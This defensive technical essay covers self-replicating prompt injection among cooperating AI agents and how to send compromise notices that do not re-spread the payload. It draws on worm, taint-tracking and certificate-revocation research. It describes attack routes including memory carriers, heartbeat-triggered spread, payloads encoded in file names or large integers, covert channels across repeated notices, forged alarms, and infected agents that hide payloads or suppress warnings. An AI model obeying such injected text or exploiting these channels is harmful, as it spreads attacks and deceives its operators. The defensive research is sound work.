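# Warning other AI agents of a compromise without passing on the injection

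## How an injected instruction spreads between agents, and what a compromise notice is

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, a memory and a way to send messages. Developers often put several agents on one job. One might read web pages, another plan, and a third write code or send mail, each working from what the others have written. An outsider can exploit this with a web page containing text that an agent mistakes for an instruction. If the instruction includes copying the text into outgoing messages, the agents that receive those messages may obey it too. A *compromise notice* is a message telling the agents and programs that use an agent's outputs (its *downstream consumers*) that some of those outputs are suspect. Many of these consumers are language models themselves, so a notice that quotes the harmful text exposes them to it.

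A model's *context* is everything it reads before it produces its next output, including the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, a web page it has just fetched, notes from an earlier session, and messages from other agents. The *runtime* is the ordinary software around the model that delivers messages, stores memory and enforces permissions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), the model supplies inference and planning, while the runtime, which Matsuoka calls the "harness", supplies prompts, memory, tools, credentials and network access. An agent without write permission cannot delete protected data on its own, whatever it has read. Both the model and the runtime can send a warning, but a hostile web page can sway only the model.

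### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

*Prompt injection* is text placed in an agent's input that the agent follows as an instruction, although its operator did not give that instruction. The *payload* is that text, together with whatever it tells the agent to do. David C gives a simple case in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's request and the candidate's line as one run of text, and may act on both.

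Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Attackers typed commands in SQL, the language of database queries, into web forms, and the database ran them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent separation, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers may therefore never be able to stop prompt injection completely.

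Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. They start from the fact that a model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the word "send" gets the same numbers whether it appears in the operator's instructions or in a stranger's email. They then ask how well any detector could use the numbers inside the model to tell where a piece of text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time.

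The argument is weakest for the deeper layers of the network, where the numbers for each token also reflect its position and its neighbours. Trusted and untrusted text could in principle separate there. Pant and colleagues assume that they do not, and much of the result depends on that assumption. The theorem is a decent argument against anyone who promises perfect prevention, but it does not estimate how often a real model goes wrong. It also exempts systems in which a strict enough runtime outside the model decides on tool use, message routing and memory writes.

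Engineers have tried to restore the missing distinction between instructions and data. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes one attempt, in which every instruction and every piece of data goes into a typed block with its own identifier, and training steers the model to carry out only the instructions that an explicit call names. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) judges that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are useful practice but create no hard security boundary. This applies to a compromise notice that quotes a payload below a written warning such as "do not obey the following".

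### The infection cycle

A *self-replicating injection* also makes the agent pass the payload on to other agents. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, built such injections for three open-source agent frameworks whose agents keep files between sessions and talk in shared channels. They break the spread into five steps:

1. Exposure: the agent reads the attacker's text in a channel, a document or a web page.
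2. Writing to a carrier: the agent saves the text, or a paraphrase with the same effect, somewhere that will outlast the session.
3. Re-reading: the saved text comes back into the agent's context later, often because the runtime loads it automatically.
4. Transmission: the agent sends out a message that contains the payload.
5. Replication: another agent reads the message and starts again at the first step.

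A *carrier* is anything that stores a payload and later shows it to a model, such as a memory file, a queued message or a log. Zha and Wang favoured the file of pending tasks that a runtime consults at each scheduled wake-up, or "heartbeat". After the first hostile message, no human had to act again. They also found that agents obeyed payloads in files loaded as part of the user's turn more readily than those in files loaded with the standing instructions, though they report the difference only as "high" against "lower".

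An infection can spread quickly without the second and third steps. When Zha and Wang removed one framework's permission to send messages, the payload stayed in the agent's files but could not spread. When they removed its permission to write files instead, the payload spread but did not persist. Removing both permissions stopped the infection, but it also stopped the agent from doing its job.

A payload in a file causes harm only after three steps happen in order: someone writes the tainted text, a read brings it into a model's context, and the model takes a high-risk action, such as messaging another agent or running a command. Zha and Wang therefore treat reading as the dangerous operation, whereas older security work focused mainly on writing. In what they call an *exposed read*, the model receives the file's contents or a free-text rendering of them. In an *opaque read*, an ordinary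 program inspects the file and returns something bounded, such as an error code or a hash. They drew this distinction for files and did not discuss notices, but it applies to notices too. A notice that quotes or freely paraphrases a payload is an exposed read for every agent that receives it.

They also distinguish contaminated agents from infected ones, which affects what a notice can truthfully claim. An agent is *contaminated* once its context has held untrusted text, whether or not it obeyed that text. Zha and Wang choose this broad test because no general procedure can determine whether a given text influenced a model's later decisions. An agent is *infected* if it has adopted the payload and acts on it or spreads it, and establishing that takes judgement. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) seeded teams of coding agents with self-spreading ideas. They had a second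 model grade each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3 for signs of the planted idea, and counted only a 3 as infection. The runtime can observe contamination because it can track what it put into the context, but a log doesn't directly show whether an agent is infected.

Asking an agent whether it has been compromised is unreliable. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), an infected memory file leads an agent to write the hostile instruction into documents it shares, in a section presented as house style. The infection stopped spreading when the memory failed to keep the instruction, because the agent then never wrote that section. When the memory did keep it, the agent checked a document returned from the attacker's server and found nothing wrong, because the instruction in the document matched what it already remembered.

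Morris II, named after the internet worm of 1988, was the first demonstration of a self-replicating prompt spreading through a retrieval store. A retrieval store is a database from which software fetches passages relevant to the current request and adds them to the context. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built email assistants that saved every message in such a store, including a hostile email. When an unrelated email arrived from a third person, the software fetched the hostile one as background, and the model copied the prompt into its reply along with private data. The recipient's assistant then stored that reply. They tested this in a laboratory with models from late 2023, and in a revised version of the paper they put the rate at one newly infected assistant for every five emails generated. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) contains an earlier mock-up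 in which a prompt mails itself to a user's contacts, but the researchers supplied the mail tool's answers themselves.

### Direct messages, shared memory and queues

The simplest route is a direct message from one agent to the next. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) sent a payload down a chain of agents in which the first read a web page, the second managed a database and the third wrote code. The payload held separate instructions for each role and a blank field that filled with stolen data along the way. They compared systems in which every agent sees the full message history with systems in which an agent sees only part of it, from its predecessors. With partial history, a single agent that fails to copy the payload breaks the chain. With full history, later agents still see the payload. A compromise notice therefore has to reach every agent that has read the suspect sender's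 words, which may be many more agents than the sender wrote to.

Agents also tend to accept messages from other agents without question. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes victims that mistake hostile directives for legitimate coordination updates, the same kind of message as a compromise notice. A message can also do damage without containing an order. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) lists an attack in which a reply is so long that it pushes the recipient's standing instructions out of its context.

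Shared memory works differently because a note has no addressee, so the writer does not know who will read it or when. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, lists the stages of spread as writing, retrieval, promotion (moving a private note into the common store) and reuse by other agents. By the end, a poisoned private note can influence an agent that never saw the original attack. Restarting the infected agent may not help, because the instruction can persist in two places that *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) lists as separate threats. One is agent memory that the software saves at the end of a session and reloads at the next, and the other is a group-chat history that all participants keep rereading.

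A message queue holds messages or tasks until a consumer collects them. The coding agents of Papadopoulos and colleagues took their subtasks from a queue and also used private messages and shared files. The first infected agent could only send private messages, so the experiment did not test whether an injection can spread through the queue. The runtime holds a queued item between the write and the read, so it can put the item in *quarantine*, where no model reads it until something has checked it. There is no such interval when the runtime delivers a direct message at once.

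Papadopoulos and colleagues also distinguish systems where the architecture does the copying, such as a retrieval store that saves every incoming text verbatim, from systems where an agent has to adopt the idea and choose to pass it on. They focus on the second kind. A notice might change what an agent chooses to forward, but it won't stop a database from saving and serving text automatically, so someone has to remove the entry.

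### The compromise notice, and a worked example

To be useful, a compromise notice must identify the suspect agent, which of its outputs are affected and since when, and what the recipient should do about them. A system of four agents illustrates how to fill in these fields. Agent A assigns tasks, B reads web pages, C plans, and D sends mail to the outside world. The runtime numbers every message and memory write in a single log.

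B opens a page that contains a self-replicating injection. The log numbers only messages and memory writes, so opening the page has no entry number, but it happens just before entry 18. When B comes under suspicion, the log is as follows:

| Entry | Written by | What it is | State |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 | B | message to C | read by C |
| 19 | B | message to C | read by C |
| 20, 21 | B | messages to C | unread |
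| 22, 23 | B | notes in shared memory | unread |
| 24 | C, from entry 18 | note in shared memory | stored, possibly read |
| 25 | C, from entry 18 | message to D | unread |

Three of the fields look easy to fill in: the compromised agent is B, the affected entries start at 18, and recipients should leave unread entries unopened. A careless notice is more likely to get the list of outputs wrong. B wrote entries 18 to 23, and a notice that lists only those misses 24 and 25, which C wrote. Entry 25 is arguably the most urgent, because D can send mail outside. To find it, the runtime needs *taint labels*, which mark items that came from an untrusted source or were derived from one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tagging each item with its origin and keeping the tag attached through every stage, including handoffs between agents. Under Zha and Wang's conservative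 rule, whatever a contaminated agent writes is tainted until a check outside the model clears it, a step called *declassification*. C became contaminated when it read 18, so 24 and 25 are suspect even if C ignored the payload and took only a harmless fact from the message.

Few experiments have tested such notices, and most of what follows about how they fail comes from research on attacks. The failure most specific to language models is that the notice itself contains the injection. Suppose B, trying to be helpful, explains the problem by quoting the page to everyone. A received none of messages 18 to 25, but now has the injection in its context. A notice made only of codes and entry numbers would avoid quoting the page, though what B can safely be allowed to write is a separate question.

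A notice can also fail because a compromised agent suppresses it. In one of Lee and Tiwari's attacks, the last agent in the chain leaves the payload out of its answer, so the user sees an ordinary reply containing a malicious link. A payload that can make an agent hide it could presumably also make the agent stay silent about the compromise, or make C drop a warning meant for D. Nobody in that experiment tried to send a warning, so this is an inference, though a small one.

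The evidence on forged notices is closer to direct. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of agents in a live laboratory, an outsider tried to get an agent to publish a fake "System Broadcast" on a simulated social platform. The broadcast contained encoded instructions for other agents to send their identifiers to a third party and post a false alarm about an imminent data wipe. The agent refused, and it said of similar attempts with invented system tags that "fake authority tags don't grant authority". This one refusal doesn't show what the other agents would have done if they had read the broadcast. A forged notice can also do harm without containing a payload. In the example, an infected B could announce that C is compromised and have the system shut out an agent it needs.

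The notice may come too late. Zha and Wang find that the heartbeat interval is the main limit on the speed of spread, since an infected agent transmits at its next scheduled turn. They infer that where agents wake often, every reachable agent could be compromised within minutes. This goes somewhat beyond their tests, which followed chains of three hops, but spread on that timescale would be a problem for any procedure that waits for a person to approve the warning. In the example, the notice has to arrive before D opens entry 25. If D opens it and then emails someone outside, the runtime can still quarantine 20 to 23, but it cannot recall the email.

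## What a contaminated agent can safely be allowed to send

In the four-agent example, B has opened a hostile page and D has not yet read entry 25. B is the only agent that has seen the page, so it looks like the natural author of a warning, but its next message is also the one most likely to contain the payload. Zha and Wang's proposed defence against worms includes a rule about what an agent in B's position may send. They do not discuss warnings, so the conclusions here about compromise notices are inferences from that rule.

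### The re-entry defence

The defence aims to break the sequence of tainted write, exposed read and high-risk action. In simplified symbols:

W(f) < R(f) < A

The write W and the read R involve the same carrier f, and "<" means "happens before". The write and the read can be days apart. An agent may save a note on Monday that does no harm until a scheduled task loads it on Friday, so a filter that inspects one turn at a time can miss the connection between the two.

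The definitions are broad. A carrier is tainted if its current version is under an attacker's control, came from outside, or came from a contaminated agent. Reading a message from another agent contaminates the reader, just as reading an email or a web page does. A high-risk action is anything that can persist, amplify, execute or propagate the influence of tainted text. These actions include writing to shared state or trusted memory, running shell commands, changing permissions, and sending messages to other agents or outside systems.

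This breadth is deliberate, since no general test can find the agents that the text influenced. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), bases its argument for this on the halting problem. An agent could simulate an arbitrary program and perform a forbidden action only if the program stops. A checker that could always tell whether such an agent is safe could also tell whether any program stops, which no algorithm can do. The paper extends this reasoning to whether a given input makes an agent depart from its intended behaviour. The proof concerns arbitrary agents with unlimited memory, so a detector might still do well on the agents people actually run, but a security proof can't assume that the detector is always right.

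Zha and Wang therefore have the runtime enforce two rules that don't depend on what the model made of the text:

- **Re-entry rule:** the runtime denies an exposed read of a tainted carrier to any agent that still has high-risk powers. Opaque reads remain available.
- **Attenuation rule:** once an agent has made an exposed read of untrusted text, the runtime denies its high-risk actions or requires approval for them.

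Files that the runtime loads automatically need extra protection because anything written to them will be read later. The runtime seals the files that define an agent's identity and policies, and admits notes to long-term memory only after they pass a typed check.

Theorem 1 in their paper states that under these rules no attacker-controlled content can complete the sequence, however many agents or carriers it passes through. The proof has two cases. In the first, an agent tries to load a file that contains the tainted text. The runtime denies this exposed read because a tainted write came before it, so the text never reaches the model. Passing the text through several files does not help the attacker, because the last file also received a tainted write before the attempted read. In the second case, the text arrives from outside, perhaps from a web page, so there is no earlier write for the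 runtime to catch. The runtime permits the read, marks the agent as contaminated and denies its high-risk actions. Anything the agent writes afterwards is tainted, so a later attempt to read it falls under one of the same two cases.

The proof needs four assumptions. Every exposed read and every high-risk action must pass through the runtime. This assumption fails if an agent has a shell that can open files and network connections directly. Taint labels must survive restarts and stay with the stored object, so that renaming a file doesn't remove its label. The system must start from a state that someone has verified as clean. Only a mechanism outside the model may remove a label, because if B could declare its own output safe, the payload could include an instruction to do so.

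Zha and Wang tried the defence on one of their three frameworks. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated, but they have not yet published measurements of the delay it adds.

### What the theorem guarantees

The proof and the rule that the runtime enforces do not quite match. Zha and Wang call a history safe for a file if every exposed read of it comes before every tainted write. For shared memory, this means that once B has written note 22, no model may ever read that note, whatever powers the model has. The definition also has no step for cleaning a file, so the note would stay closed even after someone had checked and rewritten it. In a team where most agents read outside material, nearly every write is tainted, so agents would soon be able to write to shared memory but not read it.

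The re-entry rule is looser, because it denies the read only to agents with high-risk powers. If C gives up messaging and its other high-risk powers, it may read note 22. That read comes after B's tainted write, so the rule doesn't enforce Zha and Wang's strict definition, though they describe it as doing so. The part of the proof on files assumes that the runtime always denies such a read, so it doesn't cover C.

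The theorem can still hold in this case. Reading the text contaminates C, and the attenuation rule then denies C's high-risk actions, which breaks the sequence at the action instead of at the read. This works only if C does not regain its powers while the text is still in its context. Zha and Wang require a context reset or an outside check before the runtime restores those powers.

Two weaknesses remain. The proof assumes that the runtime denies every high-risk action by a contaminated agent, but the attenuation rule also allows these actions with approval. If a tired administrator approves a message that contains the payload, the worm spreads, so the guarantee depends on careful approval. Zha and Wang also let contaminated agents write ordinary output files, provided the runtime labels them. An agent without high-risk powers could read such a file and copy the payload into a file of its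 own, so the payload could move around the system without triggering a high-risk action.

Under the theorem, an agent with tainted text in its context cannot message others, run commands or write to shared state unless an outside check allows it. This follows almost directly from the rules, and the proof is mainly useful for identifying what the runtime has to control. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the payload disappears, that the agents' summaries are accurate, or that the team can keep working, since an attacker who gets tainted text into every agent's context can strip them all of these powers.

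*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a more careful result about a rule much like attenuation, using software that checks each step of the proof. It compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same runtime but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak. This holds when, at the first untrusted read, the runtime permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. The basic result covers runs that end, and assumes that each injection triggers a single tool call and that the model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance. The result concerns leaks of private data and excludes multi-agent systems, so it does not prove that the rule would stop a worm.

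Dongol's small test cases still show why the timing of restrictions matters. In one, an agent reads a hostile email, then a secret, and only afterwards locks its tool for sending messages, so the injection can make it send the secret before the lock. In another, an agent gets its tools back while an old email is still in its context, and the email can make the agent misuse them. The runtime should therefore withdraw B's power to send when B opens the page, because if it waits until B's messages look suspicious, entry 18 will already have gone out.

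### Why the defence also blocks a free-text warning

A warning from B to A is a message to another agent, which makes it a high-risk action. The rule that stops B from spreading the worm also stops it from explaining the danger in its own words. An exception for warnings would be unsafe because the runtime would have to identify them by their text, and an attacker can word a payload as a warning.

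A message from another agent counts as untrusted text, so any agent that reads B's explanation becomes contaminated and loses its high-risk powers. Even if the explanation were harmless and well-meant, sending it to A, C and D would leave the whole team unable to take high-risk actions.

The attenuation rule also blocks B's ordinary work. Under outright denial, the log in the example would have ended before entry 18, because B could not have sent C messages or saved notes in shared memory after opening the page. B's job is to read pages and report on them, so its operator will probably want the version that lets messages through after a check, and some checks will pass a payload by mistake. Compromise notices are needed for those mistakes and for the many systems that enforce no such rule.

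That leaves two ways to send a warning. The runtime can write it without using any of B's words, or something outside the model can clear what B has written. For the second, Zha and Wang list several forms of declassification, including signatures, human approval and "bounded extraction", which takes only a limited kind of value from the text. A signature would be little use on its own, because B's signature on a payload proves only that B sent it.

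Human approval works better if the person approves an exact message. In one of Dongol's cases, a user approves a reply, but the runtime treats this as permission to send any one message. The injection then causes the agent to send private data instead of the approved reply. An administrator who tells the runtime to "let B send one warning" would run the same risk.

Zha and Wang let a contaminated agent write labelled output files, so B could put its full account in one for a human investigator. The notice to the other agents would then contain only the file's number.

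### A notice of 39 bits

Zha and Wang call the result of an opaque read a bounded certificate, but they don't say how large it may be. Size matters because they allow structured diagnostics, such as a compiler's error message, which often quotes the faulty line of code. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) take a more exact approach, ranking each type of value by how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, a choice from a fixed list carries a limited number of bits, and free text has no limit.

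A bounded notice about B needs five fields:

| Field | Value | As sent | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspect agent | B | 01 | 2 |
| First suspect log entry | 18 | 0000000000010010 | 16 |
| Last suspect log entry | 25 | 0000000000011001 | 16 |
| Reason | Code 2: sent messages after an untrusted read | 010 | 3 |
| Requested action | Code 1: leave unread entries unopened | 01 | 2 |

Two bits can identify one of four agents, and sixteen can identify one of 65,536 log entries. The operator writes the eight possible reasons and four possible requests in advance. The total is 39 bits, slightly less than a five-letter word takes up at eight bits per character.

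The range runs to entry 25 so that it covers both B's and C's tainted entries. In a busier log, the same range might include untainted entries by A. The runtime would then have to either hold those too or send several notices.

An attacker would not normally control all 39 bits. The runtime can fill in the agent, the entries and the request from its own records, leaving B to choose at most the reason, which is three bits. B can also influence the last entry number somewhat by writing more or fewer messages before the runtime stops it. D's model doesn't need to see the raw codes, because the runtime can look them up and show D a fixed sentence with the entry numbers filled in.

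*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest experiment to such a notice. It splits an agent into a quarantined model, which reads the untrusted text, and a privileged model, which chooses the actions. The quarantined model may pass on only integers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. In a bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model read the bug report and returned a bug category from a list of about fifty, the numbers of the files involved and the relevant line numbers. These outputs are close in form to a bounded notice.

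An instruction planted in the bug report succeeded in 98.9% of runs against an ordinary agent and in none against the split one. The split agent fixed fewer bugs, 45.0% compared with 68.3%, because bug reports contain details that codes and line numbers can't express. In two simpler tasks, shopping and arranging meetings, it did about as well as the ordinary agent. Jacob and colleagues tried only one planted instruction per task. That is limited evidence, but the result depends mostly on the design, which keeps the attacker's words from reaching the privileged model. An agent that only has to leave some messages unopened needs far less detail than one repairing software, so keeping a notice brief should hurt performance less.

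A helpful addition can easily undo this protection. Suppose the operator gives B a 200-character field to explain the reason. The instruction that Jacob and colleagues planted in the bug reports was under 170 characters, so it would fit in full.

File names are also free text. An infected agent can choose the names of the files it creates, and many file systems allow names of up to 255 bytes. Jacob and colleagues avoid this problem by sending a file's position in a sorted list, which ordinary software converts back into a path for the privileged model. This is safe because the names come from a clean copy of the code. If B named the files in shared memory, converting the number back would show D whatever B had written in the names, so D should see only the number.

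Web addresses are riskier to send because the attacker can write almost anything after the site's name, and a recipient with a browser might visit the page. The runtime can replace the address with a number and keep the original where only an investigator will see it.

Even a number needs a size limit. Jacob and colleagues argue that an integer cannot contain an instruction, but a hundred-digit integer can hold about forty characters of encoded text, which a capable model might decode. The ratings in their shopping task ran from 0 to 10, too small a range to hold such text. In the notice, the fixed width of sixteen bits sets a similar limit.

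Information also accumulates across repeated notices, and thirty-five of them carry about as much as that planted instruction. A healthy agent is unlikely to piece the bits together, but an infected one that already knew the code could, giving B a slow private channel to it. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to prevent this sort of decoding. The runtime could similarly merge notices about the same incident and cap how many it sends. Timing can also carry information. In another of Dongol's cases, the user approves the exact text of a reply, but an attacker can tell from the reply's arrival time whether a secret matches that text.

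A bounded notice can still be false. Thirty-nine bits are enough to accuse C instead of B, or to mark the entire log as suspect. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their design, where an attacker might cause the quarantined model to return misleading values. If the runtime fills in the fields, B cannot lie about them directly, but the runtime may be acting on a false alarm. The size limit keeps new instructions out of the notice but does not limit the harm from the four requests that recipients already know how to obey, so the operator should choose those requests knowing that a notice may be false.

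### Designs that keep untrusted text from the deciding model

Jacob and colleagues built on the dual-model pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. That pattern also has a privileged model that chooses actions and a quarantined model that reads untrusted text. The quarantined model's answer goes into a variable that the user can read but the privileged model can only refer to by name. Under this pattern, an agent could send a notice that variable 7 is suspect and leave a person to open it.

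The danger comes when software fills in the variable on delivery. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a user asking an agent to email the day's schedule to their boss. Even if the steps are fixed in advance, a hostile calendar entry can still change the content of the email. A human boss would receive a misleading email, but if the recipient were another agent, its model would be reading the attacker's text.

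CaMeL, a 2025 system, adds stricter control over where data may go. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a privileged model writes a plan from the user's request, and a quarantined model without tools processes the untrusted data. A custom interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants injections in simulated office, travel and banking tasks.

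Under CaMeL, the step of sending a notice would have to be in the plan before any model read the page. The policy could allow log numbers and codes in the notice but refuse any text derived from the page. This guarantee would depend partly on the interpreter, which uses a restricted form of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that Python's flexible types and error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security. A fixed record of 39 bits avoids much of this difficulty, because a small program can check every field.

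Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, is more flexible. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES hides the data in a variable so that the planning model stays uncontaminated. The planner can query a quarantined model about the variable and restrict the answer to, say, yes or no. The answer keeps its untrusted label but also gets a label for its type, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer and still reject untrusted text. A 39-bit notice would fit this scheme well, because the operator could permit it as a known type while still treating its contents as untrusted.

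In tests on AgentDojo, attackers succeeded 152 times against a basic planner with no policy checks. FIDES with its checks on allowed no successful attacks. Costa and colleagues reviewed three apparent successes by hand and rejected them. But they left restricted answers out of the version they tested because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need them. The result therefore supports the labels and the policy checks but provides no evidence about restricted answers, which a bounded notice would use.

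Even a restricted answer can leak information. Dongol points out that an injection in a dual-model system can corrupt only the quarantined model's answer, but that answer may depend on everything the model was shown, including secrets. If a quarantined model chooses the reason code for a notice, it should see the suspect text and nothing confidential, because each notice could otherwise reveal up to three bits of a password.

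All of these designs protect the deciding model inside one system. A compromise notice may have to reach an agent outside it, whose runtime doesn't support FIDES labels and treats every incoming message as ordinary text. A free-text warning that was safe behind its label becomes dangerous again there, but a notice made only of codes and numbers still has no room for the payload, even if the label is lost on the way.

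## When to send a notice, and whether to believe one from a suspect sender

Even when a notice leaves out the payload, its recipients must decide whether to believe it. Suppose agent D receives a notice that agent B's messages are suspect, and B itself triggered the notice. If the notice is true, an attacker may control B, so D has little reason to believe anything B sends, including the notice.

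### Why a notice against its own sender is credible

D can get out of this circle by asking why B would send such a notice. If B really is the sender, then B detected that it is compromised, B made a mistake, or an attacker's text made B send the notice, perhaps to disrupt the team. In the last case, B has followed an injected instruction, so it is compromised and the notice is still true.

The argument supports only the claim that B is compromised, not the other details in B's notice. An attacker might have B report that its messages are suspect from entry 20 onwards, so that C keeps trusting entries 18 and 19. Recipients should treat the range in B's notice as a minimum, and the runtime should take the starting point from its own record of when B opened the page.

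This argument comes from reasoning, not from experiments on agents, but web security already relies on a similar one. A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the site. Anyone who steals the site's matching private key can impersonate the site, so the authority has to revoke the certificate, usually by adding it to a published list.

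*Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, 2019), the internet standard RFC 8555, requires a certificate authority's server to accept any revocation request signed with the certificate's own private key, whoever signed it. The owner is entitled to revoke the certificate, and a request from a thief shows that the key is stolen and the certificate should be revoked. *Revoking Certificates*, a guide from the certificate authority Let's Encrypt, explains how a stranger who finds a leaked key can use it to revoke the certificate. In Mozilla Bugzilla's *Let's Encrypt*, a thread about the authority's failure to revoke compromised certificates within 24 hours, a commenter similarly argues that a request signed with the key and marked "key compromise" is evidence of compromise.

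The comparison with agents is imperfect because only someone who holds the key can produce the signature, whereas a healthy agent can send a notice by mistake. A signature also proves the compromise without spreading it, since someone who finds a leaked key can sign a public statement and keep the key offline. There is no comparable way to prove that a text is an injection without showing the text to something.

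Owners can also prepare a revocation before anything goes wrong. Users of the encryption system PGP, for example, can create a revocation certificate and store it somewhere safe. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Revocation via ACME using pre-signed artifact* compares this to a signed request that would help a website owner who has lost the key in a ransomware attack. An answer in the forum thread *Equivalent to PGP revocation certificates?* suggests backing up the account key separately instead, because that key can also authorise a revocation.

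An operator can write the notice about B before B reads any outside material. A payload that arrives later can't change the wording, but it might still stop B from sending the notice, so the runtime must be able to send the notice without B.

### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that B sent the notice. An outsider who can send one in B's name can shut out a healthy agent. The runtime should identify the sender from the connection the message arrived on and ignore any name in the text.

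It also fails when B accuses another agent. If an attacker made B report that C is compromised, the report is evidence against B but not against C. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons*, guidance for certificate authorities, describes a similar attack. Alice applies for a certificate and leaves her application on a public site, which seems harmless because it contains only her public key. Eve copies the application and obtains a certificate for her own site with Alice's key in it. She then reports the key as compromised. If the authority believes her and revokes every certificate with that key, Alice's site loses its certificate too.

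Mozilla prevents this by limiting what an unproven report can do. If the person reporting can prove they hold the private key, the authority must revoke every certificate that uses it. Without that proof or other evidence, the authority may revoke only that person's own certificates. By the same rule, an unsupported notice from B should affect only B's outputs.

This limit is harder to apply to agents because other agents build on B's outputs. C's entries 24 and 25 become suspect along with entry 18. The runtime finds this connection in its log, so B hasn't accused C. But an attacker could have B write to every agent, wait until they have read the messages, and then send a notice against itself. The notice would be true, and a runtime that suspended every agent that had read B's messages would shut down the whole team. The runtime can limit this damage by holding the unread entries and letting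 C continue with work that doesn't depend on them.

An attacker can also provoke alarms without controlling B. If a web page contains an obvious injection, a careful agent might report it every time it opens the page. B would be contaminated but not infected, and its reports would be accurate, but the attacker could use them to halt the team. The notice should therefore have one reason code for reading hostile text and another for acting on it, and the first should trigger a milder response.

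An "all clear" message from B is not evidence that B is uninfected, because a payload can instruct B to send it. If infected and healthy agents send the message equally often, receiving it does not change the probability that B is infected.

An agent's report about itself may lower the runtime's trust in it, but only a check outside the model may restore that trust. If an agent accuses another agent, the runtime needs corroboration before acting against the accused. Agreement from a second agent is weak corroboration if both have read the same page, since the same payload could have prompted both accusations. The runtime's log, or an attempt by the accused agent to use a forbidden tool, is better evidence.

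Certificate revocation is similarly hard to reverse. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (RFC 5280; Cooper, 2008) lets an authority mark a certificate for removal from the revocation list only if the certificate has expired or the authority has lifted a temporary "hold". Mozilla doesn't permit a hold as a reason for revoking a website's certificate. It also lets authorities change a recorded reason to key compromise, but not from key compromise to another reason. A hold suits agents better than permanent revocation because an operator can clear B's context, check its stored files and put it back to work.

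Cooper's standard also has a field for the known or suspected start date of the compromise, which may be earlier than the revocation date. The first suspect log entry in a bounded notice serves the same purpose.

### Warnings that recipients can check for themselves

A recipient that can test a warning doesn't need to trust its sender. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2005) describes a system in which computers automatically warn one another about internet worms and test the warnings they receive. The warnings are automatic because people respond too slowly to worms like Slammer, which infected over 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Recipients test them because any computer sending a warning might itself be infected.

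Their solution was the *self-certifying alert*, a proof that a particular program is vulnerable. The alert names the program and the type of weakness, and contains the messages that exploit it. A computer that receives one checks it in four steps:

1. It starts a copy of the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one.
2. It alters the attack messages so that, if the attack succeeds, it triggers a harmless test function.
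3. It sends the altered messages to the copy. If the test function runs, the program is vulnerable.
4. It discards the virtual machine and builds a filter that blocks messages exploiting the weakness in the same way.

Computers pass on only the alerts they have verified, and limit how many they will check from each neighbour. A bogus alert therefore wastes a little computing time and is not passed on. The check can miss a real attack, but Costa and colleagues report that it produces no false alarms.

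The drawback is that every alert contains the means of attack. The Slammer alert was 457 bytes long, and 376 of those bytes were the worm's own message. This was acceptable because only the sealed copy processed the message. If a runtime delivered a payload to D's model in the same way, the alert would be an exposed read and could infect D.

A runtime could adapt the idea by keeping the payload out of the notice and testing the suspect entry. It would show entry 18 to a disposable copy of D with imitation tools, and record only whether the copy tried to misuse them. This would show whether D is likely to obey the entry. If so, the runtime has good reason to withhold the entry from D, even if B turns out to be healthy.

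A negative result would be weaker evidence than it is for ordinary software, because a language model may obey the same payload on one run and ignore it on the next. If a payload works 20% of the time, a single test misses it 80% of the time, and ten independent tests still miss it about 11% of the time. Vigilante also requires the tested program to have the same configuration as the real one, but an agent's context changes with every message it reads. The filter is harder to reproduce too, because Vigilante derives it from the exact steps by which a message takes over a program, and a paraphrased payload has no such fixed sequence.

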